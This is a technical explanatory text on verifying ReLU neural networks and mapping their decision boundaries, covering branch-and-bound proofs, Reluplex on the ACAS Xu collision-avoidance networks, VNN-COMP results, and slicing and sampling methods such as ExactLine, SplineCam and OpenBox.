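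The number of neurons limits this method too. Ten neurons that receive the same 256 inputs have ten running totals, which allow up to 257¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations. The finished diagram can be far smaller, because many of these combinations may never occur and others can merge because they lead to the same answer. The reduction depends on the network and on the order in which the diagram tests the inputs. Large or fractional weights allow more combinations, because fewer partial inputs then have the same total.

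## Proving one claim about every input without listing the boundaries

To check that a collision-avoidance system never reports "all clear" when another aircraft is straight ahead, we only need to determine whether any input describing that situation gets that answer. We don't need a list of every decision boundary.

A verification program tries either to prove that no input covered by the claim gets the forbidden answer or to find a counterexample, an input that does. It may run out of time first, because the problem is NP-complete. But it doesn't have to check every activation region separately, because one calculation can often rule out the forbidden answer in many regions at once.

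### Bounding, dropping and splitting

A network with one input x and two hidden neurons is enough to show the method:

- Neuron 1 outputs h₁ = max(0, x).
- Neuron 2 outputs h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5).
- The network's output is h₁ − h₂.

Suppose an alarm sounds when the output is above 0.6, and we want to prove that no x between −1 and 1 sets it off.

We start by bounding each neuron. Neuron 1's weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ is between 0 and 1. Neuron 2's sum lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.5. The output is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is not low enough to prove the claim. The bound is too high because it combines h₁ = 1, which requires x to be 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5.

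Bounds that keep x in the formula avoid part of this error. On this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. And h₂ is never below (x − 0.5)/2, half of its neuron's sum, because ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and raises a negative one to zero. When we subtract the second line from the first, x cancels, so h₁ − h₂ is never above 0.75.

This is still above 0.6, so the program splits the problem on a neuron that can switch, such as neuron 1:

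- **Neuron 1 off:** x is between −1 and 0. Neuron 2's sum is then between −1.5 and −0.5, so it cannot switch on and the program can drop it. The output is 0.
- **Neuron 1 on:** x is between 0 and 1, and h₁ = x. Since h₂ is never below x − 0.5, the output is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, which proves the claim. When neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 can still switch, but the program doesn't need to split on it because the bound is already below 0.6. The proof therefore needs only two cases, although the range contains three activation regions.

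If the alarm had sounded above 0.4, the claim would have been false, and splitting could not have proved it. The program would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.7, where the output is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

This method is a form of branch and bound. Good bounds also help programs that use Serra and colleagues' mixed-integer encoding, because they allow a smaller constant M. Fang and Serra advise keeping M as small as possible, since a very large M causes numerical problems.

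### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues designed their 2017 program, Reluplex, to delay splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. The simplex method gives every variable a value and then corrects the values that violate a constraint. Reluplex uses two variables for each neuron, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the weighted sum should produce.

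In their example, two neurons compute x and −x before ReLU, and the network adds their outputs. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at zero, and the program repairs them as follows:

1. The network's output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The two neurons' outputs must add up to 0.5, so raise neuron 1's output to 0.5.
3. Neuron 1 now outputs 0.5 from a sum of zero, which ReLU does not allow, so raise its sum to 0.5.
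4. Neuron 1's sum equals the input, so set the input to 0.5. This makes neuron 2's sum −0.5, which agrees with its output of zero.

All the rules now hold, so the input 0.5 answers the question, and the program never had to split.

Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it goes, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed the state of all the others. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it can sometimes trace the cause to a much earlier split and undo everything since then.

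Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers were tested on eight simple questions about aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. The best of the other solvers answered three, and two answered none. Each question had an input for the solver to find, so the comparison doesn't cover proofs that no such input exists.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

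The aircraft networks come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement, which together take up less than three megabytes.

There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right) and recommends the one with the lowest score.

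Earlier certification tests of the system covered 1.5 million simulated encounters but not the inputs between them. Katz and colleagues therefore used Reluplex to check ten claims. Here, "clear" is short for "clear of conflict".

| | Claim | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
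| 2 | Distant and much slower intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
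| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex tried 171 combinations of claim and network. It proved the claim in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. The runs that finished took about ten days of computing altogether.

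A complete list of regions would have had far more entries than these searches had splits. Gaines and Bi's five-input networks averaged about five million regions with only 64 neurons, while Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network for claim 3.

Claim 3 covers a small set of inputs, with distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Claim 7, which Reluplex could not settle, covers every direction and heading, and distances up to 60,760 feet. Katz and colleagues also tested how much a given input can change without changing the advisory. For one input, proving that the advisory stayed the same took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each value, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

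The counterexample to claim 8 was an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to claim 2 turned out to be acceptable because the claim was stricter than it needed to be. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so "clear" can get the worst score after a turn, even when the intruder is far away.

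These proofs also depend on rounded arithmetic. Reluplex regularly measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects it if it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee a correct result.

### From ten days to six hours

Researchers now compare their programs at an annual competition called VNN-COMP, which still includes the ACAS Xu claims. These claims have become easy. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven programs settled all 186 combinations of claim and network, taking at most 116 seconds on each combination. Each of the three therefore needed at most six hours for the whole set, including the claim that Reluplex had failed to settle. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

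The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses the kind of bounding and splitting shown above and runs on graphics processors. It also adjusts its bounds automatically, whereas we adjusted ours by choosing a slope of ½ for neuron 2. The best programs now largely use this approach. The table shows how many claims α,β-CROWN settled in seven of the 25 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
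|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Logical formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
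| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard it is to prove claims about a network. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled every claim about it. Some of those claims allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow small changes to every pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN did not settle more than a third of the claims about them. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use an operation called attention that multiplies computed values together. They do not divide the input space into regions with one affine map each, so a program has more to approximate.

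Another benchmark shows how much verification depends on the neurons that can switch. It contains networks from earlier competitions, some of them rewritten so that more neurons can switch, without changing the functions they compute. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the benchmark's claims, and the next best program settled 35%.

The logical formulas are random satisfiability problems with up to 100 variables, turned into networks much as in the hardness proofs. Three programs determined whether each of the 100 problems had a solution, and half did not. So problems encoded this way are not always hard in practice, at least at this size.

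The proofs for images mostly cover very small changes. For the vision transformers, no colour value may change by more than 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers that allowed changes of 1 to 15 steps, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 claims and proved none.

The percentages in the table don't apply to images in general. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out claims that a basic method could already prove, so the success rate on unfiltered images would probably be higher. But the benchmark designers also made the transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and training them to resist small changes. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

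*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 programs. α,β-CROWN again came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. The competition also introduced a format for writing claims that can cover several networks at once, such as the claim that two networks give similar outputs for every input in a set.

### When programs disagree about a proof

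In the 2025 competition, a program called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 claims about CIFAR-100 photographs. Another program, α,β-CROWN, reported counterexamples to 29 of the same claims. NNV left only ten claims unproved, so the two programs must have contradicted each other on at least 19.

The organisers settle such disputes by running the network on the counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same input break a claim on one machine and satisfy it on another. They counted none of NNV's results as wrong when they required an exact violation, but 19 when they allowed a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its errors.

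One benchmark tests for false proofs. It contains 50 false claims with counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but its team designed the benchmark. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of the claims, and another program, CORA, reported proofs for 18.

The 2026 rules are stricter. A counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the forbidden range by no more than 10⁻⁴, the program that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against programs that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs extremely close to a boundary may still change category depending on how a computer runs the network.

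The disputes arise because many verification methods treat the network as if it used exact numbers, while a real computer rounds at every step. The difference is negligible for most inputs, but it can change the answer very near a decision boundary. Kaulen and colleagues would like programs to eventually produce proofs that other software can check. Checking them would catch errors in the search, but a proof could still be about the exact network rather than the rounded one.

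### What a proof covers

A program can only check a claim that someone has written as a formula. Claims about aircraft can often be written this way because the network's inputs are distances and speeds. No comparable formula exists for what a photograph shows, so the claim in the image benchmarks is that every image very close to a photograph with a known label gets that label. A proof of this claim does not cover a second photograph of the same object from another angle.

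The allowed changes can be tiny even when they represent something physical. One benchmark, for a camera that moves around a room, covers changes such as a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

Researchers who favour formal guarantees reply that a proof can cover every input of interest if the network takes only a few input values. The safety certificates in the table have to hold throughout a control system's permitted range, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of those claims. These researchers also argue that a second network can describe more realistic changes. In one benchmark, a network takes a handwritten digit and produces slanted versions of it, and the claim covers all the versions within a given range. Three programs settled all 72 claims. However, the proof covers only the images this second network can produce, which may not match the way people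 slant their digits.

A similar problem affects a benchmark for text. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. The claim is that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. A rewording that the designers did not think of may also fall outside the box.

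Even a proof that covers every input is only about the network. The proof of Claim 3 shows that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear" for certain sensor readings, but not that the readings are correct or that the recommended turn prevents a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an existing analysis of safe flight regions to check that following the advice avoids collisions.

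A benchmark about a small drone also includes the drone's motion in the claim to be proved, which is that the controller keeps the drone stable. Another network, trained to approximate how the drone moves, supplies that motion, so a proof would apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

The best argument for formal guarantees is that testing has the same gaps and more. A simulated encounter also depends on a model of the world and on someone's idea of a correct answer, and it covers only one input at a time. The text benchmark paper adds that a small verified classifier could screen the inputs to a larger system. This would be useful, but the guarantee would cover only the classifier, and the larger system could still give a bad answer to any input that got through.

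### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

General-purpose verification programs don't require an understanding of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an understanding makes proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's internal parts, how it computes its answers. The study used very small transformers, with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest number in a list. Its proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy rather than rule out a forbidden answer.

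Knowing how the model works can reduce the number of checks a proof needs, as a simplified calculation shows. If a list contains four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy. Now suppose we know that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. Attention gives each number in the list a weight, which in these models can also depend on the last number. For each possible last number and each pair of numbers, we can check that the larger of the pair gets enough extra weight. Ignoring the effect of position, this takes 64 × 2,016 = 129,024 checks, plus a check that the copying works. If we also know that the last number hardly affects the weights, we can check the 2,016 pairs once and allow for that small effect.

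Each allowance weakens the guarantee, because the proof must cover the case where every small effect takes its worst possible value at the same time, even if no actual list produces that combination. The same thing happened in the two-neuron example, where the simplest bound combined values of h₁ and h₂ that never occur together. Checking every list avoids this, so it gives the tightest possible bound but takes the most computation.

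Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the mechanism leads to shorter proofs. They also found that the tightness of the bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to allow for large errors and guarantees little.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to compare explanations, where the better explanation guarantees higher accuracy with less computation. The paper also cites further work on compact proofs from 2024 and 2025, by Wu and co-authors and by Jaburi and co-authors.

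The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A trained model differs from any neat description of it in many small ways that follow no pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each, and the allowances add up. Gross and colleagues also could not greatly shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. Both problems appeared in one-layer models on a task describable in one sentence, so the method is far from working on a large language model.

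They suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of what typically happens. This could give much tighter figures for larger models, but the figures would no longer be guarantees, because an estimate that treats the leftover errors as typical could be wrong on rare inputs where those errors add up instead of cancelling.

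## Mapping the boundary on lines, planes and samples

A verification program can only prove or disprove a claim that someone has specified. To find where a network's answers change without starting from a claim, researchers map the boundary on a slice (a line or plane through the input space), or test many inputs and examine the answers. Both methods work on networks with millions of weights, but a slice contains almost none of the input space, and sampling leaves gaps between the tested inputs.

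### Following a line

A slice is tractable because it has only one or two dimensions. Along a straight line, each first-layer neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so the neuron switches at most once. A first layer of d neurons therefore cuts the line into at most d + 1 segments. Within each segment, the second layer's sums also change at a constant rate, so a second layer of d neurons cuts each segment at most d times. Three layers of 100 neurons produce at most 101³ segments, or about a million, while the same neurons have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns.

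Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, built an algorithm called ExactLine on this fact. Their example is a network that takes a person's age and income and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 a year expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady rises in between. With income in thousands, the score is max(0, −1.7 × age + income + 3) and the premium is max(0, 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3). ExactLine works as follows:

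1. Compute each neuron's sum at both ends of the line. The score's sum goes from −1 to 2, and the premium's from 4 to −2.
2. Find where each sum is zero. The score's neuron switches on a third of the way along, at age 23⅓, and the premium's neuron switches off two thirds of the way along, at 26⅔.
3. Sort these points. They divide the decade into three segments, each with a single affine map.

Suppose we add the rule that the lender approves any score above 0.5. The sum reaches 0.5 halfway along the line, so within the decade the answer changes only at age 25.

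In a deeper network, the first layer turns each segment into another straight segment, so the algorithm can repeat the steps for the next layer and map the new cuts back to the original line. The algorithm often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons, because most of the neurons never switch between on and off along the line. On lines from a black image to a photograph, the largest of three image classifiers divided each line into about 14,000 segments on average.

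Sotoudeh and Thakur also applied ExactLine to one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. On a line that varied the distance to an intruder in a head-on encounter, they found a stretch where the network advises "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left". A plot of sampled points on the same line did not show it. After repeating this on many lines, they found an area behind the aircraft where the network can advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left.

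A finer set of samples would eventually have hit the "strong left" stretch, but nobody could have known how fine it had to be without knowing how wide the stretch was. ExactLine removes this problem along each line, but a small area of unexpected advice could still go unnoticed between the lines.

The results also depend on the choice of line. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared lines from an image to an adversarial example with lines of the same length in a random direction. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the lines to adversarial examples had a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit of length as the random lines. Random lines can therefore understate how finely a network divides the space in the directions where its answer is easiest to change.

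### Cutting up a plane

On a plane, a network with N neurons and random weights has about N²/2 regions, which a computer can still list for thousands of neurons. Humayun and colleagues wrote SplineCam to do this for trained networks too:

1. Choose a polygon on the plane, such as a square around an image.
2. Each first-layer neuron's hyperplane meets the plane in a line. Find the points where these lines cross each other and the sides of the polygon.
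3. Join neighbouring crossings along each line. The smallest closed loops in the resulting network of edges are the first layer's regions.
4. Cut each region in the same way for the second layer and then for each later layer, as in a full enumeration.
5. Pull back the hyperplane where the final scores tie to get the decision boundary on this polygon.

The program finds the loops by following each interior edge twice, once in each direction, because the edge borders two regions. The work for each region grows at most quadratically with the number of lines that cross it and requires no linear programming.

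For an untrained layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found about 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. This was roughly 400 times slower per region, so network size still affects the speed. Humayun and colleagues used a machine with eight graphics processors. They also replaced VGG16's max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small patch of the image, with simpler operations. The results are exact for the modified network, apart from rounding.

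A slice can show differences between networks. Humayun and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on handwritten digits and took the same slice through both. The fully connected network had 318 regions on the slice, while the convolutional network had 8,814 despite having slightly fewer parameters. The convolutional network's neurons share weights, so each weight contributes to many region borders.

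If a network has two inputs, the plane is its entire input space, so the map is complete within the polygon. Qi and colleagues used such maps to watch a boundary form during training. The data were points in two interlocking half-moons, and as the regions became finer, the boundary gradually came to follow the gap between the half-moons.

### Pictures from the boundary

Once SplineCam has computed the boundary on a plane, one can view points on that boundary as images. Humayun and colleagues did this for two small classifiers.

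On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the researchers looked at the boundary between tops and trousers. Images on the boundary had recognisable features of both, which they took as a sign that the boundary was good in that area. On MNIST, they looked at the boundary between the digits 2 and 3, on a plane where the network mistook one 3 for a 2. Some of the boundary images were clearly 3s, so the boundary there may be in the wrong place.

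The MNIST result is the more informative of the two. Every point on a plane through three images is a weighted mixture of those images, so a point between a top and a pair of trousers will tend to look like both, wherever the boundary is. A clear 3 on the boundary is harder to explain by mixing. A person can see that the image is a 3, but an arbitrarily small change can make the network classify it as something else.

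### How much one plane can show

A plane misses almost every piece of the boundary. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 784 inputs can divide the input space into roughly 10³⁰¹ regions, but one plane can cross at most 500,501 of them, so even a million planes would miss nearly all of them.

The boundary can also move out of a slice but still exist elsewhere. Humayun and colleagues tracked the boundary of a classifier of two cat breeds on fixed planes during training. Between the 100th and 150th passes over the data, the boundary moved out of view on one plane. Someone who saw only the later picture might conclude that the network no longer told the breeds apart.

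*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows one network's decision boundary on four planes through the same image. The boundary is sharply curved on two of the planes and flat on a third. On the fourth, which is spanned by two random directions, it is very far from the image. All four pictures are accurate, but a reader could not predict the other three from any one of them.

Humayun and colleagues are more optimistic and suggest that one slice might be enough to describe the regions near an image. They cut 20 small squares in random directions around each of five training images and found that the average region size varied 13 to 30 times less between squares than the size of individual regions did within a square. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an average over many regions always tends to vary less than the individual regions do. The size of the regions also gives little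 information about where the decision boundary lies.

Slices with more dimensions would miss less of the boundary. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) lists extending SplineCam efficiently to such slices as future research. The number of regions grows quickly with each added dimension, which limits how many dimensions the slices can have.

### A region that random samples miss

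Samples can come from the whole input space, which avoids the restriction to a plane. But a small region can easily escape them, as a network with a single hidden neuron shows. The network has 20 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its neuron outputs

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19).

An alarm sounds if the output is above zero. The combinations of inputs that set it off lie around the corner where every input is 1. This region is long in some directions, since if 19 of the 20 inputs are 1, the other can have any value above 0. But it fills only 1/20! of the allowed space, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A computer that tested a billion random combinations per second would need about 77 years, on average, to set off the alarm once.

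A verification program would find the region almost immediately, because the sum is largest when every input is 1. ExactLine would also find it if given the line from the corner where every input is 0 to the corner where every input is 1, because the neuron switches on 95% of the way along. But if given a line where x₁ varies and the other inputs stay at 0.5, ExactLine would correctly report that the alarm never sounds on that line.

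Random samples can still guarantee, with some confidence, that the alarm is rare. If a million independent random inputs never set it off, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three inputs in a million would. This holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. The alarm could go off far more often if an attacker searches for inputs that trigger it, or if all 20 input values tend to be high together.

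### Searching outwards from an image

Researchers can find boundary points more efficiently by bisection. They start with two inputs that get different answers and test the midpoint. The midpoint's answer must differ from that of at least one end, so they keep a half whose ends have different answers and repeat. Twenty steps shrink the gap to about a millionth of its original length. Bisection uses only the network's answers, so it works for any activation function. It finds one place where the answer changes, but the line may contain others, possibly closer to the starting image.

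Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used bisection to study the surroundings of 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072 numbers each. They worked in two stages:

1. For each photograph, an optimiser looked for the smallest change that altered the answer. It then looked for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for up to 50 directions.
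2. The researchers took random mixtures of these directions, 100 for each number of directions, and found a boundary point along each mixture by bisection.

The boundary stayed close to the photographs. Its distance grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and it was usually not much farther away between the chosen directions than along them. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large, continuous areas. This contradicts earlier suggestions that these examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

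It also fits the pictures in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, where the boundary looks distant on a random plane. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only a small component along any particular 50 of them, so it can miss a boundary that is close in all 50.

The study has three limits. Fifty directions cover less than 2% of the dimensions, and 100 mixtures are a sparse sample of a 50-dimensional space. The optimiser may have missed smaller changes, so its distances are upper bounds. The researchers also left out boundary points that would need impossible pixel values. For the ordinarily trained network, this sometimes removed more than half of the sampled directions, possibly those in which the boundary was farthest away.

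The training method affected the boundary more than the network's architecture or accuracy did. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, moved the boundary farther from the photographs and made it flatter. Sotoudeh and Thakur had found a related effect with ExactLine, where networks trained to resist small changes had up to five times fewer segments on the same lines.

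Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary is more curved near adversarial examples than between two test photographs. Pictures of decision boundaries often show planes through several photographs, so they may make the boundary look simpler than it is near adversarial examples.

### Do retrained networks have the same boundaries?

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in a random order, so two runs produce different networks. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, tested whether the networks' decision boundaries also differ. They took the plane through three random CIFAR-10 training images, recorded the class each network predicted at 2,500 points on it, and coloured the points by class. They repeated this for 500 planes and measured how often two networks predicted the same class.

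| Network | Agreement between retrained copies | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

The pictures from different runs of one architecture look alike, and wider convolutional networks agree more. Different convolutional architectures also have similar boundaries, while the transformer and the MLP-Mixer differ from them and from each other. The researchers describe this as strong reproducibility, but the table shows that two copies of ResNet-18 disagree at about 16% of the points. They can disagree on at most about 9% of the test images, because each copy gets fewer than 5% of them wrong. Comparing the copies on test images alone would therefore miss much of the difference.

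*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) uses such a comparison, defining the variability of a boundary as the chance that two training runs give different labels to an input from the data. This measure is better than the planes for checking whether replacing a model will change its answers on ordinary inputs, though the planes are better for seeing what lies between those inputs. Sarwate (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, proposes comparing the distribution of the networks' confidence instead. Two networks could have the same distribution and still be confident about different inputs, so a match would not show that their boundaries coincide.

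Somepalli and colleagues found much less agreement between retrained copies of networks that were only just large enough to fit their training data. They gave 20% of the training images a wrong label and trained versions of ResNet-18 with different widths. At a width of 10, compared with 64 in the standard network, the planes broke up into many small areas, whose positions changed when the network was retrained. The error on test images also peaked at this width. In wider networks the areas merged again and the error fell.

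The researchers tested whether the small areas were just islands around the mislabelled images. They measured the distance from an image to the edge of its area by bisection in ten random directions. In wider networks this distance grew even for the mislabelled images, although the test error fell. The extra errors at a width of 10 must therefore come mainly from fragments that the network did not need to fit the wrong labels.

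*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) claims that a well-trained network ends up with an approximately linear boundary. That is hard to reconcile with the heavily folded boundaries that SplineCam computes. Part of the paper's evidence appears to come from projecting all the data onto two dimensions. Paiton and colleagues warn that a projection can put distant inputs in the same place and distort distances, while a slice does neither. The 2022 paper also concedes that a linear boundary cannot explain why networks have more trouble with cats and dogs than with other classes.

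### Away from real images

Somepalli and colleagues chose planes through three real images because other planes show very little. When they first shuffled the pixels of each image, the plane through the shuffled images had only a few large, smooth areas. One network classified every image of random pixels as a bird. They also prove that if a network's output changes slowly enough from one input to another, the output is nearly constant over most of the input space.

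This is a good reason to look near the data, but a plane through three photographs is only partly near the data. Most of its points are blends of two or three photographs, which a camera would rarely produce. The agreement scores therefore measure how networks treat these blends and may not hold for unfamiliar photographs.

A class can cover little of the input space and still be easy to reach. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) takes random slices of the input space and increases their dimension until they reach inputs that the network confidently assigns to a given class. The more dimensions an object has, the fewer a slice needs to meet it, just as a random line in three dimensions usually misses another line but hits a plane. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose input space has 3,072 dimensions, slices with far fewer were enough. The paper concludes that the set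 of inputs for each class has nearly as many dimensions as the input space. A second training run gave consistent results.

### Counting pieces and holes

A slice can give the wrong answer to questions about a boundary's overall shape, such as whether all the inputs classified as "dog" form one connected area. The six-neuron network rejects an input exactly when x and y are both greater than 1, so the inputs it accepts form one connected area. But on the line x + y = 4, it accepts inputs with x up to 1, rejects those between 1 and 3, and accepts those from 3 onwards. The accepted inputs appear to be in two pieces because the inputs that connect them lie off the line.

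The same can happen on a plane. Somepalli and colleagues counted the separate areas on 1,000 planes for each network. Their counts are useful for comparing networks, but they don't give the number of separate areas in the full input space. Areas that look separate on a plane may join outside it, and others may not meet it at all.

Two inputs belong to the same area if the answer stays the same along at least one path between them. Somepalli and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Fawzi and co-authors that searches for such paths. If the path consists of straight segments, ExactLine can check every point on it and so prove the connection for a ReLU network. A failed search doesn't prove that the inputs lie in separate areas, because it may have missed a path.

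Holes are harder to count. The usual tool for samples is persistent homology, which links points that are close together, gradually increases the distance that counts as close, and records which loops and cavities last. In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2026) trained small networks to bend a line segment into a curve and sampled 500 points along it. In one case the ends of the curve came close without touching, and persistent homology detected a loop that did not exist. The method's results depend on the sampling density and the distance measure.

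Beshkov's alternative uses linear programs to check whether points in different activation regions have the same output. It correctly found no loop in that case. It also showed that networks simplify the shape of their data from layer to layer more gradually than earlier work with persistent homology had indicated. Beshkov studies the shape of a network's outputs rather than its decision regions, but samples from a decision region would raise the same problems of density and distance. The exact method needs the inequalities for many activation regions, which Beshkov says takes too much computation to be practical for inputs with many dimensions.

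For small enough networks, one can compute the shape of the decision boundary without sampling. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) does this for 50 untrained ReLU networks of each design. In shallow networks, the numbers of pieces and holes in the boundary hardly changed with the width of the layers. In deeper networks, these numbers varied more between networks, and they also changed with width when there were more than two inputs.

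## Grouping similar regions in trained networks

A list of a hundred million regions could be much shorter if the network computed nearly the same function on most of them, because one description could then cover many regions. Researchers have shortened the list by leaving out regions that contain no data and by grouping regions with similar activation patterns or affine maps.

### Only the regions that contain data

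Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, list only the regions that training data reach. Their method, OpenBox, goes through the training inputs one at a time:

1. Run the network on the input and record the activation pattern.
2. If the pattern is new, compute the region's affine map and the inequalities that define the region, and store both.
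3. If the pattern is already on the list, move on to the next input.

OpenBox's running time depends on the number of training inputs, not the number of regions in the network. If a later input falls in an unlisted region, OpenBox adds that region to the list.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on points in a plane and on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They also trained a second version of each network whose weights could not be negative and were mostly close to zero. This made the weights easier to interpret and hardly changed the accuracy on the clothing pictures.

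| Data | Training inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions found | Regions found with restricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 20,000 | 22 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 8,000 | 10 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 8,000 | 10 | 23 | 18 |

The first layer of each image network has eight neurons. If their hyperplanes are in general position, they cut the 784-dimensional input space into 256 regions, so the training images fall in fewer than a third of them.

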